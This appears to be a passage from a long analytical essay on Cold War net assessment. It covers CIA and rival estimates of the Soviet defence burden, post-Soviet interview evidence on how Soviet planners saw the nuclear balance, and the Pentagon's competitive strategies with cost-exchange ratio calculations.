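In May 1976 the CIA announced that it had been badly wrong about those prices. A year earlier it had estimated Soviet defence spending at 29 billion rubles for 1970 and 34 billion for 1975. Noren gives the new figures as 40 to 50 billion for 1970 and 55 to 60 billion for 1975, all in constant 1970 prices. The estimated burden rose from under 8 percent of GNP to between 11 and 13 percent. The ranges partly reflected two definitions of defence. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put 1970 spending at 40 to 45 billion rubles using American budget categories, and at 45 to 50 billion using a broader definition like the one the Soviets might use.

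The new percentages imply a Soviet GNP of about 370 billion rubles in 1970. The old spending estimate of 29 billion rubles is just under 8 percent of that, so the revision changed the estimate of spending but left the estimate of GNP about the same.

About 90 percent of the increase came from the new understanding of prices and costs, and very little from the discovery of larger programs. The Soviet Union had no more tanks than the CIA had thought, but it was paying much more for them, which meant that its arms industry was less efficient than the CIA had believed. A reader who saw only that estimated spending had risen sharply could easily have concluded that the threat had grown by the same amount.

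The revision damaged the CIA's reputation. David Chu, a senior Pentagon analyst, told an advisory panel that officials increasingly distrusted the estimates, particularly the comparison with GNP. Two outside critics, the former CIA employee William Lee and the economist Steven Rosefielde, suspected that the agency had revised its figures only because intelligence sources had supplied a Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, far above the CIA's own. The agency replied that it was already repricing Soviet weapons and would have reached the new estimate anyway. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because the CIA was reluctant to disclose its sources and methods. *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure* (Becker, 1980) lists this reluctance among the causes of the controversy.

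The higher estimate meant that the burden was heavier than analysts had believed, but it did not immediately change the trend that had worried Marshall. The burden still did not seem to be growing. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which covers 1967 to 1977, reports that spending grew by 4 to 5 percent a year but took an almost constant share of GNP, 11 to 12 percent on the narrower definition and 12 to 13 percent on the broader one.

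CIA analysts then missed a slowdown in Soviet defence spending. They went on reporting growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, and in 1981 they forecast that spending would keep rising through the decade. In 1983 they concluded that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that growth in total spending had slowed substantially. Noren recalls that senior people in the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted this finding, at a time when President Reagan's military build-up was gathering speed.

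Slower Soviet military growth did not necessarily mean a lighter burden, because the economy was slowing as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that the CIA and DIA agreed in 1986 that the burden had risen from 12 to 14 percent of GNP in the early 1970s to between 15 and 17 percent in the early 1980s. The CIA's later series, in 1982 prices, falls from 24 percent in 1951 to 14 percent in 1959 and then stays between 14 and 16 percent until 1990. Whether the burden appeared to grow in the 1970s thus depended partly on which year's prices an analyst used.

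### The case for a higher figure

Lee and Rosefielde thought the CIA was still underestimating the Soviet effort. Lee took the total output of the Soviet machine-building industry, subtracted everything that seemed to go to civilian users, and treated the rest as weapons. The method was clever, and an archival document from 1937 shows that Soviet officials had worried about foreigners doing this. But it is very sensitive to error. If an industry produces 100 units and an analyst estimates that civilians took 80, that leaves 20 for the military. If civilians really took 84, the military got only 16, so underestimating civilian use by about 5 percent overstates military output by 25 percent.

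Harrison collected the rival estimates for 1980:

| Estimate for 1980 | Basis | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget, as published | Mainly pay and upkeep of forces | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | Soviet published data | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, by the accounting of 1989 | Weapons purchases and research included | 48.9 | 7.9% |
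| Dmitri Steinberg | Reconstructed Soviet national accounts | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | Building blocks | 94 | 15.2% |
| William Lee | Machine-building output left after civilian uses | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| DIA | Official budget plus shares of other state spending | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

As Harrison points out, the CIA and its fiercest critics had ended up with similar estimates. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every percentage in the table uses the same official Soviet GNP figure of 619 billion rubles, and an error in that figure would make all of them wrong.

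Marshall also thought the CIA's estimate was too low. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018), he and Abram Shulsky complained more generally that complex calculations in such work can look objective and precise even when the data are poor or manipulated. They wanted analysts to consider the motives of whoever supplied the data and to keep looking for new sources, including subjective and imprecise ones. This advice is sensible, but it makes an estimate harder for others to check.

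In the late 1980s two Soviet economists, Khanin and Seliunin, argued that official statistics had greatly exaggerated the country's growth. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Revenge of the Skeptics*, the American economist Richard Ericson calculated that if Soviet GNP was only half to two-thirds of what the CIA believed, the direct burden was between 25 and 30 percent. A burden of 15 percent becomes 30 percent if the economy is half as large, and a burden of 17 percent becomes about 25 percent if it is two-thirds as large.

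Ericson keeps the CIA's figure for military spending and changes only the size of the economy. But if Soviet managers exaggerated what their factories produced, managers of arms factories may have done so too, and part of the military figure would also have to come down. Trachtenberg (2018) recounts in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan went further than Ericson and said economists had thought the Soviet economy roughly three times as large as it turned out to be. With the same military spending, an economy one-third the size would raise the CIA's 15 percent burden to 45 percent, which is hard to believe of a country at peace.

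### What Soviet and Russian sources revealed

In early 1989 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, still put defence spending at 3 percent of GNP, but on 30 May Gorbachev admitted to 9 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. The CIA and DIA stood by their higher estimate.

Later Russian evidence did not settle how much of Soviet GNP went to defence. Masliukov, who had headed the Soviet planning agency, and Glubokov wrote in 1999 that the share was 8.6 percent in 1989, or 10 percent with items such as investment in arms factories and stockpiles for wartime mobilisation. Steinberg went to Moscow in 1990 and 1991 to ask statisticians and former defence-industry managers about hidden costs. The highest total he could reach for 1989 was 133 billion rubles, about 14 percent of the GNP figure that Masliukov and Glubokov used.

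In 1991 or 1992 somebody sent the economist Peter Wiles an unsolicited photocopy of a secret Soviet report, dated January 1981 and signed by an official named Konoplev. Its figures for military spending in the late 1970s were higher than every published estimate. Wiles and Harrison thought the report was probably genuine, and Harrison could not see who would have gained by forging it. However, nobody could establish where it came from, and Harrison could not fully explain some of its figures.

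The people who made the admissions of 1989 and 1999 had helped run the system and may have left things out. But Steinberg, who was looking for hidden costs, found a total slightly below the CIA's range. The evidence for a burden in the low or middle teens is fairly good. The burden could have been a quarter or more only if the Konoplev report is authentic or the economy was far smaller than the CIA thought.

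Moynihan considered the CIA's record on the Soviet economy bad enough to justify abolishing the agency. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, answered the charges in a CIA review of its analysts' writings. He could cite an independent panel of economists, commissioned by a House committee in 1991, which judged most of the agency's reports on Soviet economic growth up to 1988 to be accurate and timely. The panel also found flaws in how the CIA measured the Soviet economy, especially in comparison with the American one. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* also defends the agency, but concedes that its analysts sought "false precision" when they tried to distinguish 2 percent growth from 2.5 percent.

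The two sides were partly talking about different things. CIA analysts noticed the Soviet slowdown early, and in 1977 they called a marked reduction in growth almost inevitable. They could be right about the slowdown and still be wrong about the economy's size. Being right about the slowdown only partly answers the criticism for a net assessor, because the burden of military spending depends on the economy's size.

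### Commitment or strain

A high burden suggests that a rival's leaders care a great deal about military power, because they are giving up so much else for it. It also suggests that they will find it difficult to keep going. American readers of the same estimates often noticed only one of these implications.

The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* treated Soviet spending in the 1970s as a measure of commitment and called on the United States to catch up. It found little substantial evidence that economic trouble would hold the Soviets back. According to the newspaper article *Report speculates on Soviet military spending* (1988), scholars contributing to a SIPRI volume put the Soviet military burden at 10 to 15 percent and thought the CIA's estimates of the late 1970s had helped Reagan's build-up win approval in Congress. The correction in those estimates had mostly revealed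 Soviet inefficiency, but if the scholars were right, it helped persuade Congress that the Soviets were strong.

Lee and Rosefielde agreed that the burden was high but drew different lessons. Rosefielde concluded that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for war. Lee thought the Soviet economy had reached its limit and that Washington was wrong to pursue arms control, since only the United States could still expand its effort. Schlesinger and Marshall also saw an opportunity in the strain.

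The two views are compatible. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) attributed the steady growth of the Soviet military budget to the leadership's priorities and to a bureaucracy that maintained them, and expected the worsening economy to make the budget harder to bear. Soviet motives may also have been less aggressive than total spending suggested. According to History News Network, a later study that Marshall sponsored found that the defence industry had a decisive influence on the build-up, and that American analysts who missed this had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness.

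How much strain a country can take is harder to estimate than the burden itself. Harrison sets out a model in which the Soviet economy must cover three minimum needs: replacing worn-out equipment, keeping the population reasonably content, and matching American military power well enough to deter an attack. An economy of 100 that needs 80 for the first two and 15 for the third has 5 to spare. If the economy and its civilian needs then grow by a fifth, to 120 and 96, while the cost of deterrence doubles to 30, the country needs 126 and can no longer meet all three needs.

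Harrison doubts that this explains the Soviet collapse. The minimums are seldom so rigid in practice. Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 despite civilian shortages and Allied bombing of its cities. Studies of market economies have found no strong link between peacetime military spending and growth, although the Soviet economy may have been less adaptable. The timing also fits poorly. In the late 1980s Gorbachev reduced what he thought the country needed for deterrence, but the economy still began to collapse in 1990. Noren attributes the collapse more to badly designed reforms, falling energy prices and the loss of central control.

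The defence burden was more useful for understanding the choices facing Soviet leaders than for predicting when a collapse would come. In July 1988, in the Department of Defense's *Soviet Financial Balance Sheet*, a senior Pentagon official asked Robert Gates at the CIA to reassess how economic trouble was pressing Gorbachev to change foreign policy or military spending. A 1989 intelligence estimate, reprinted in the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, predicted that Gorbachev would move more resources to the civilian economy and that defence would take a shrinking share of Soviet output until the end of the century.

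## Finding out how the rival sees the balance

Economic strain changes a rival's policy mainly through how its leaders interpret it. Soviet leaders might have believed they were winning the rivalry, losing it or about to be attacked, and an assessor who did not know which could hardly predict what they would do. American analysts often resorted to mirror-imaging, assuming that Soviet planners thought like Americans.

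American estimators forecast in 1955 that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 that it would have about 1,000 long-range missiles by the middle of 1961. Neither forecast came true. Balzer explains in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* that the estimators assumed the Soviets would follow the American example and build a large force to strike the other side's homeland. They also filled gaps in the evidence with American figures, such as when they used what American industry could do to forecast that Soviet factories would produce 500 missiles a year. Soviet leaders believed that about 200 intercontinental missiles would be an adequate deterrent in the early 1960s.

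McNamara made the opposite mistake. He considered nuclear superiority useless and a waste of money, and he believed that Soviet leaders had drawn the same lesson from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Balzer recounts that McNamara told an interviewer in 1965 that the Soviets had given up the race for numbers. American forces levelled off at 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones, but by 1975 the Soviet Union had 1,572 and 815. Mirror-imaging can therefore make a rival look less threatening than it is, whereas worst-case assessment errs only by overstating the threat.

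Marshall and his colleagues had two remedies. One was to study how Soviet institutions made decisions, in the hope of predicting choices that an efficient planner would never make. The other was to repeat the assessment using Soviet planners' measures, scenarios and fears instead of American ones.

### How Soviet institutions chose their forces

Early in the Cold War, RAND analysts predicted that the Soviets would build new bomber bases deep inside the country, along the Trans-Siberian Railway. The latest bombers had the range to operate from there, trains could supply the bases, and American aircraft would have had trouble reaching them. The Soviets instead kept using exposed runways near the border, which they had built for aircraft with a shorter range. The analysts had worked out what a sensible planner would do when starting from scratch. They might have done better by looking at how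 the US Air Force chose its own bases, since it was also influenced by existing runways and habits.

Loftus and Marshall looked for the reasons behind such choices in Soviet history and in the structure of the Soviet military, and Schlesinger built on their work. They emphasised the German invasion of 1941, which Schlesinger thought had left Soviet planners preoccupied with another attack from Western Europe, this time with American help. The United States had what he called a "Pearl Harbor complex" and had rushed to build bombers and missiles that could cross oceans, while the Soviets invested in air defence and in nuclear weapons that could reach Europe.

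Rivalry between the services had the same effect. Air defence had its own service, with high standing in the Soviet military. The Ground Forces controlled the missiles until 1959 and had little interest in attacking targets on another continent. According to The Strategy Bridge, Graham Allison, then a doctoral candidate working with RAND, attributed the early Soviet inferiority in nuclear weapons to the army's dominance. These preferences then persisted through routine after the reasons for them had weakened. Schlesinger described military organisations as "sluggish organisms" that held on to outdated doctrines, and cited the large sums the Soviets still spent on stopping bombers after missiles had become the greater danger.

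James McConnell of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, doubted that history and culture mattered so much and argued that analysts should pay more attention to what each side was able to do. In *The Interacting Evolution of Soviet and American Military Doctrines*, McConnell (1980) found nothing in Soviet ideology that would lead Moscow to reject any of the nuclear options Americans had developed. He thought the Soviets had lacked some of them because they could not yet afford or build them.

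The history of long-range missiles fits McConnell's argument fairly well. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so unsuitable that the government cut the program short, but the Soviets built better missiles in large numbers once they became available. In 1969 they overtook the United States in land-based missiles, though an analyst in the mid-1960s who relied on the army's traditional lack of interest could easily have expected them to stay behind. McConnell's argument fits the bomber bases and the air defences less well, because there the Soviets had other choices and kept to their old ones.

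### Redoing the assessment in Soviet terms

Andre compared nine kinds of analytical tool in 1990 and placed "Soviet-style analysis" among the four with the most potential for planning a long competition. An American analyst using this method values both sides' weapons as a Soviet staff officer would have, works through the war that officer expected, and applies the officer's own test of success. If the result differs from the American assessment, the two governments may react differently to the same forces.

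The broadest Soviet measure was the "correlation of forces". McConnell notes that it included more than the military balance. Soviet writers also weighed each side's economy, political cohesion, allies and popular support, so a country could improve its position without adding military forces.

John Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), contains the fullest evidence of how Soviet planners made their military calculations. Hines, a former American army officer, had spent about nine years among Washington's Soviet analysts. From 1990 he interviewed retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials in Moscow for a project that Marshall sponsored and the defence contractor BDM carried out. BDM's own two-volume report, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, appeared in 1995. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that collects declassified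 documents, published it in 2009 with an introduction, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

Hines asked everyone the same questions where he could, spoke to people separately, and went back to most of them over months or years. He checked their answers against lectures from the Soviet General Staff academy, which an Afghan colonel had largely copied word for word in the 1970s and later gave to the United States. He also interviewed American officials in late 1991 and read declassified intelligence estimates to compare what Americans had believed with what the Soviets now told him.

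The thesis prints interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side and seven Americans. About a third of the interview pages come from General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on doctrine in the General Staff. His colleagues regarded him as exceptionally well informed, but much of the account depends on his memory.

#### Scoring nuclear weapons

Soviet planners judged a nuclear arsenal by the number of its warheads, their explosive yield and their accuracy, and they thought accuracy had an especially large effect. A common Western approximation for attacks on hardened targets shows why:

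strength against silos = number of warheads × yield^(2/3) ÷ (typical miss distance)²

Doubling the yield of a country's warheads raises its score by about 60 percent, while halving their miss distance raises it fourfold. The Soviet formula may have differed, but a planner who gave accuracy similar weight could have more missiles and bigger warheads than the Americans and still believe he was losing ground. Hines reports a Soviet estimate that greater accuracy, together with other improvements, had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

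The two sides also had different ideas of what it meant to destroy a missile. In the mid-1960s Vitalii Tsygichko, who built mathematical models for the Soviet military, took part in tests in which engineers set off conventional explosives in the ground near missile silos to imitate nuclear explosions at ground level. An explosion as far as a kilometre away could disable a missile, and in some kinds of ground it could push the whole silo up three metres. The Soviets counted a missile as destroyed if its crew could not launch it within a set time, usually a matter of hours. The Americans wanted permanent damage that a satellite could see, so they planned to explode their warheads in the air and wreck the silo doors.

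By the Soviet standard, one warhead could usually disable two silos less than two kilometres apart. Soviet satellite photographs showed American silos close together and with rather little cover. In an instance of mirror-imaging, the General Staff assumed that American scientists had done similar tests and knew how vulnerable the silos were. It concluded that the United States did not expect its missiles to survive an attack and so must intend to use them first. An American analyst who knew the Soviet standard could have seen that an ordinary decision about where to dig silos looked to the Soviets like preparation for a surprise attack.

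Almost everyone Hines interviewed on the Soviet side said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. They had misread the silos, but their fear had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American war plans of the early 1960s included an option to attack on unmistakable warning of a coming Soviet attack.

#### Where the Soviets were gloomier

Soviet specialists were pessimistic about their country's ability to retaliate. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had led a missile forces committee on technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale American attack. The missile forces' own institute estimated 10 percent. For a force of 1,500 missiles, these estimates would mean 30 and 150 missiles. Poor communications were a large part of the problem. For example, only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far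 East.

Podvig (2008) writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that Americans, too, felt increasingly vulnerable because of the Soviet missile program of the 1970s, and that the American build-up that followed was largely a reaction to this feeling.

The Soviets were also gloomier about stability. Many Americans thought two large arsenals would cancel each other out. Soviet strategists expected new technology to keep upsetting the balance, and felt safe only with a clear lead. Former officials admitted to Hines that the Soviet Union had sought superiority. It had reached rough equality by the mid-1970s and some superiority by the early 1980s, but the Soviets did not feel any safer.

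This disagreement lasted until the end of the Cold War. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how both governments appealed to "strategic stability" in the arms control talks of the 1980s but disagreed about what it required. On this account, the 1991 treaty largely followed the American idea, though it looked like a compromise.

A few American writers noticed the Soviet gloom at the time. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine from around 1980 quoted a former official's view that Brezhnev would leave his successors more military power than Russia had enjoyed since its army entered Paris in the Napoleonic Wars. It then described the situation in Soviet terms and suggested that Soviet leaders might find it distressing.

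#### Where they were more confident

Soviet planners became more hopeful about a conventional war in Europe. Until the mid-1970s, the General Staff's main scenario began with a massive nuclear exchange, followed by an army advance. From 1976 it gradually adopted a scenario with four stages: conventional fighting, limited nuclear strikes, full-scale nuclear war and a concluding period. It still expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons after its first losses. But by 1981 it had concluded that using nuclear weapons in Europe would be catastrophic and would hinder its own operations.

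The planners therefore looked for a way to win before the war became nuclear. New SS-20 missiles, which could hit targets throughout Western Europe, were meant to deter NATO from using its nuclear weapons while tanks and aircraft fought. By the mid-1980s the General Staff thought its forces might reach the English Channel quickly without a massive nuclear exchange. Mearsheimer and Posen, who gave NATO a reasonable chance of holding, rated Soviet prospects lower than the Soviet planners did.

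This confidence had limits. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, wanted to cut spending on infantry and other forces and buy precision weapons. His critics replied that the Soviet Union lacked the technology to compete with the United States. A Soviet-style assessment that covered only tanks and divisions would not have shown this anxiety.

### How well the Americans had understood

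Hines found that most American observers knew the Soviets wanted to avoid nuclear war, intended to fight if one began, and were not content with equality. But Team B, a group of outside experts whom the CIA had asked in 1976 for a second opinion, wrongly concluded that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war "could be fought and won." In 1968 the leading Soviet missile institute had told the defence minister that the country could not win such a war even if it struck first.

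In a 1972 exercise, officers presented Brezhnev with the results of an imaginary American attack that had killed 80 million people and destroyed 85 percent of Soviet industry. They then asked him to press a button to retaliate. Danilevich, who was there, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked several times whether it was really only an exercise.

By the early 1980s, however, American officials tended to underestimate the risk that the Soviets would strike first to forestall an American attack. Soviet political leaders had renounced this option, but the military apparently never gave it up completely, because it doubted that it could retaliate after absorbing an attack. The interviews therefore suggested that Soviet intentions were less aggressive than many Americans had supposed, but that a serious crisis would have been more dangerous.

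Hines's most disputed conclusion was that the defence industry had more influence over the build-up than the armed services that Loftus and Marshall had studied. At one point the industry was developing twelve intercontinental missiles. In July 1969 the top Soviet defence body had to choose between two new missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, and decided to produce both. American analysts who assumed that the military had asked for all these weapons looked for a war plan that required them.

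Hines acknowledged that American programs had some influence. The Soviets often copied new American technology, such as missiles with several independently aimed warheads, but pressure from industry did more to determine how many weapons they built. McNamara was therefore partly right that each side was reacting to the other, though he was probably wrong to expect the Soviets to stop if the Americans did.

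Marshall had paid for the study but was not satisfied with it. Burr and Savranskaya infer from a memorandum he wrote in September 1995 that the argument about industry had not persuaded him. Retired generals had a reason to blame somebody else for decades of waste, but people from the industrial side also told Hines that the military usually lost disputes with them.

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long reexamined Soviet views of the nuclear balance in a 2017 article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There*. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering an attack. Many scholars believe that further competition is pointless once two countries reach this stage. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a discussion of a later book by Green, associates that view with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser. If Soviet leaders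 had shared it, they would have had little reason to worry about American counterforce weapons, which are designed to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

Green and Long studied how the Soviets perceived those weapons and reacted to them. As their title implies, they argued that Soviet leaders did not regard mutual destruction as assured. The Cato Institute, a think tank where Green is an adjunct scholar, describes his wider argument as an attempt to explain why the superpowers continued a risky nuclear competition despite its costs. The article won an award from the American Political Science Association in 2018, according to Green's staff profile at the University of Cincinnati.

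Their conclusion agrees with Danilevich, who told Hines that mutually assured destruction was a theoretical conclusion, because nobody could guarantee that a retaliatory strike would take place or do enough damage. Continued Soviet missile production is weak evidence of fear, since industry would have wanted to build the missiles anyway. The Soviet decision to strengthen the silos is better evidence. In 1966 both the defence ministry and the ministry that made the missiles opposed it, and a deputy defence minister complained that the same money would buy 72 more launchers. Brezhnev and a few others overruled them.

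### Deception, disagreement and expectation

An analyst studying a rival's thinking has to rely largely on what the rival writes, and Soviet authors often wrote to mislead. McConnell observed that they attributed their own plans to the West, partly as propaganda and partly because this let them discuss secret matters in print. A reader who knew this could learn a good deal but had no sure way to tell a disguised Soviet plan from an honest description of NATO.

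McConnell's forecasts show how hard this was. He inferred from Soviet writings that Moscow was adding a new military option every five years, beginning with all-out nuclear war and working down towards a purely conventional one. He was right that conventional war was becoming more important, but he dated a limited form of intercontinental nuclear war to about 1970. Danilevich told Hines that the General Staff began in 1978 to discuss how to respond to selective American strikes. Vitalii Kataev, a senior party adviser on defence, said that the leadership never accepted limited nuclear use at all. The orderly plan McConnell described is also hard to reconcile with twelve competing missile programs.

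Soviet officials misled their own colleagues as well. They never circulated the results of the 1972 study of an American attack. In later models, they lowered the predicted destruction by assuming that some American warheads would miss or fail to explode. An American analyst who obtained these secret figures and copied them into a Soviet-style assessment would have overestimated how confident the best-informed Soviet planners were.

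There was often no single Soviet view. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister from 1967 to 1976, thought that waiting for an American attack would repeat the mistake of 1941, and he cancelled a mobile missile program that would have made retaliation easier. Yet the participants in the defence meeting of July 1969 decided in favour of being able to retaliate. Danilevich remembered a 1960s doctrine of striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. But Burr and Savranskaya write that this was never official doctrine and that the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, forbade even discussing it.

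Witnesses also disagreed about some basic facts. The Soviets had worked on a system called Dead Hand, which would launch their missiles automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Two senior officials told Hines it was in service. Danilevich and a designer who had worked on the system said the government had rejected it.

With evidence this ambiguous, analysts could easily find support for what they already believed about the rival. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* reported in 1980 that Western hawks and doves could both cite many Soviet quotations and statistics for their opposite conclusions. Hines had seen the same thing in government. He had become less sure of Soviet intentions as he learned more about the country, and was surprised that few of his colleagues in Washington had such doubts. He recalled that both camps attacked people who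 pointed out the ambiguities more fiercely than they attacked each other.

Hines himself overstated the Soviet army's readiness to attack. In the early 1980s many American officials believed that the Soviets would use nuclear weapons almost casually, and he tried to correct this view by stressing how seriously the Soviet army was preparing to fight a conventional war. He realised his mistake only when he heard other people using his arguments to show that the Soviets were planning to start such a war, which he did not believe.

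## Choosing a competitive strategy

An official who accepts a net assessment's diagnosis still has to decide how to respond. One option is to do nothing, since a country gains little from competing where it is bound to lose or where the competition hardly matters.

Andre lists four broad approaches that the Pentagon considered in the late 1980s. A country that is ahead can invest to keep its lead. A country that is even with its rival can try to hold its own, and one that is behind can look for a way to compete from weakness. The fourth option is not to compete.

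Staying out of a competition saves money, at least at first. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, gives the example of 28 countries that rely on American nuclear weapons instead of having their own. They save money but give up some independence. Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, adds that a country may even want its rival to be stronger in some areas, such as the rival's control of its own nuclear weapons.

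Ekman's example of competing from weakness is the defence of American and allied air bases near China. At the end of 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range missiles opposite Taiwan, and by one RAND estimate, 60 to 200 of them could have put most of Taiwan's fighter bases out of action. An American THAAD battery, which shoots down such missiles, cost about $800 million. Ekman thought the United States could not afford to protect every base this way and should spend more on stronger shelters, spare runways and repair equipment.

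A government can also try to limit a competition by treaty, which may itself be a competitive move. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, argues that it suited the Soviets because it closed off a competition in which they were close to a decade behind. Pentagon officials reasoned similarly in 1988. According to Andre, they listed Western technologies that negotiators should protect and Soviet capabilities they should try to constrain. But two governments are unlikely to agree if each offers to limit only what the other does well.

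### Move, response and counter-response

Once officials had decided to compete, the Pentagon's procedure was to match a lasting American strength against a lasting Soviet weakness and plan several moves ahead. Andre gives three moves as the minimum: an American move, the Soviet response and the American counter-response. The planning period began five years ahead, at the end of the Pentagon's existing program, and ran for another fifteen to twenty years or more. The Pentagon tried to make this procedure routine from 1986 to 1990, with little success.

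Suppose the United States builds bombers that can fly low enough to avoid Soviet radar. The Soviets respond with more radars and missile batteries. The Americans then introduce stealth aircraft, which the new radars have trouble detecting. Marshall wanted planners to look at the whole sequence and ask whether the United States would be better off at the end. A planner who stopped after the first step would see only a better bomber, and one who stopped after the second might conclude that the Soviets had cancelled its advantage.

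The first move does not have to be a weapon. It can be a change in doctrine, training or organisation, and Andre stresses that it was not enough to think only about technology. He lists six ways in which a move could give the United States leverage:

- leading the rival to shift resources into less threatening forces or doctrine
- encouraging the rival to keep forces that are easy to defeat
- making the rival's existing forces obsolete, which imposes the cost of replacing them
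- building up areas of lasting military skill that shape the competition
- surprising the rival with a new capability
- making the rival doubt that an important part of its forces or plans will work

Cost imposition is only one item on this list, and *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (Mahnken, 2014) likewise treats it as one of a larger set of strategies. The items can also conflict, because a rival cannot both keep an old force and replace it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger pursued both aims with different weapons. The B-1B bomber and a new cruise missile would prevent Moscow from scrapping its existing air defences, while a stealthy new fighter would make many of the Warsaw Pact's defences against tactical aircraft obsolete.

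The Pentagon's guidelines treated every advantage as temporary and suggested releasing information about a new weapon when the rival would find it hardest to respond. Gray says the Soviet defence establishment worked in step with the country's five-year economic plans. If he is right, the best time for such an announcement would have been soon after Moscow settled a plan.

Planners could not know how the Soviets would respond, so Marshall wanted them to prepare several options and choose among them as the response became clearer. A strategy that relies on a rival's habits is also harder to carry out once the rival has read about it, and Weinberger had announced the policy in his public reports to Congress. Andre reports that scores of articles about competitive strategies appeared in the Soviet press between the autumn of 1987 and the winter of 1988, many of them by Georgiy Arbatov, the head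 of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The usual measure of cost imposition is simple:

cost-exchange ratio = rival's extra spending ÷ cost of one's own move

If a move costs $20 billion and the rival spends an extra $40 billion because of it, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means the rival has spent more than the country that made the move.

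The ratio counts only the rival's extra spending. Suppose the rival spends $40 billion on air defence over the decade after the move, but would have spent $30 billion anyway. The move has caused only $10 billion of that spending, and the ratio is 0.5. Nobody can observe what the rival would have spent without the move, so an analyst has to estimate it from earlier plans, spending before the move, or documents that become available decades later. The same problem arises with other measures that raise a rival's costs, such as export controls on computer chips.

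Officials need to calculate their own side's costs with similar care. If the United States would have bought a bomber anyway because it needed one for war, the Soviet response is a bonus and the strategy adds almost no cost. But if officials choose a worse aircraft because it will cost the rival more, they should count the lost capability against the strategy. As a Pentagon analyst, Ekman once compared two fighter programs and found that one was clearly more capable and cost-effective. A colleague defended the other by arguing that it would "impose costs" on a rival. Ekman did not understand the argument, could not answer it, and gave way.

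An average can also mislead, since the rival may respond in several ways. For example, a planner considering a $10 billion move may see a 50 percent chance that the rival will spend $30 billion on defences, a 20 percent chance that it will find a countermeasure for $5 billion, and a 30 percent chance that it will ignore the move. The rival's expected extra spending is $16 billion (15 + 1 + 0), or 1.6 times the cost of the move, but there is still a 50 percent chance that it will spend less than the move cost.

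Officials seldom went into this much detail. In a passage Andre quotes, Marshall recalled that people who had used the idea in earlier decades did "little detailed analysis". They perhaps made a rough estimate of the cost exchange, ignoring when each side would spend the money, and found the benefits almost self-evident.

Later accounts can be just as imprecise. Some historians credit Britain with imposing heavy costs on Germany before the First World War by launching HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Germany had to redesign its ships and widen the Kiel Canal, but Ekman points out that Britain had the largest navy and therefore the most to lose. Britain retired 150 ships, and its new ones cost up to 30 percent more than the preceding class. At least one study found that the two countries devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies.

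### Bombers against air defences

The standard Cold War example of cost imposition is the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences. In January 1966 McNamara cited the cost to the Soviet Union as part of his case for buying bombers. Weinberger later presented the contest to Congress as a successful competitive strategy.

Ekman cites more than 10,000 Soviet surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, used to guard a border of about 12,000 miles. Weinberger put the cost of the surface-to-air missiles alone at $120 billion. Ekman also added up what the United States had paid for its bombers, from the B-47 to the B-2, and the tankers that refuelled them, which accounts of the contest often leave out. The total was about $128 billion in 1987 dollars.

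These figures give a ratio of 0.9, so the United States appears to have spent slightly more than the Soviet Union. But the Soviet total leaves out interceptor aircraft, radars, guns and crews, and the American total leaves out modernisation, bases, personnel and operations. The Soviet total may also be too high if analysts priced the missiles as though American factories had made them.

The ratio depends even more on how much of the money each side would have spent anyway. In the table below, only the two totals in the first row come from Weinberger and Ekman. The other rows use invented assumptions to show how much the ratio can change.

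| Soviet spending | Share caused by the American move | Cost of the American move | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion (missiles only) | All | $128 billion | 0.9 |
| $120 billion | Half | $128 billion | 0.5 |
| $120 billion | Half | $64 billion (half the aircraft needed anyway) | 0.9 |
| $360 billion (if missiles were a third of the total) | Half | $128 billion | 1.4 |

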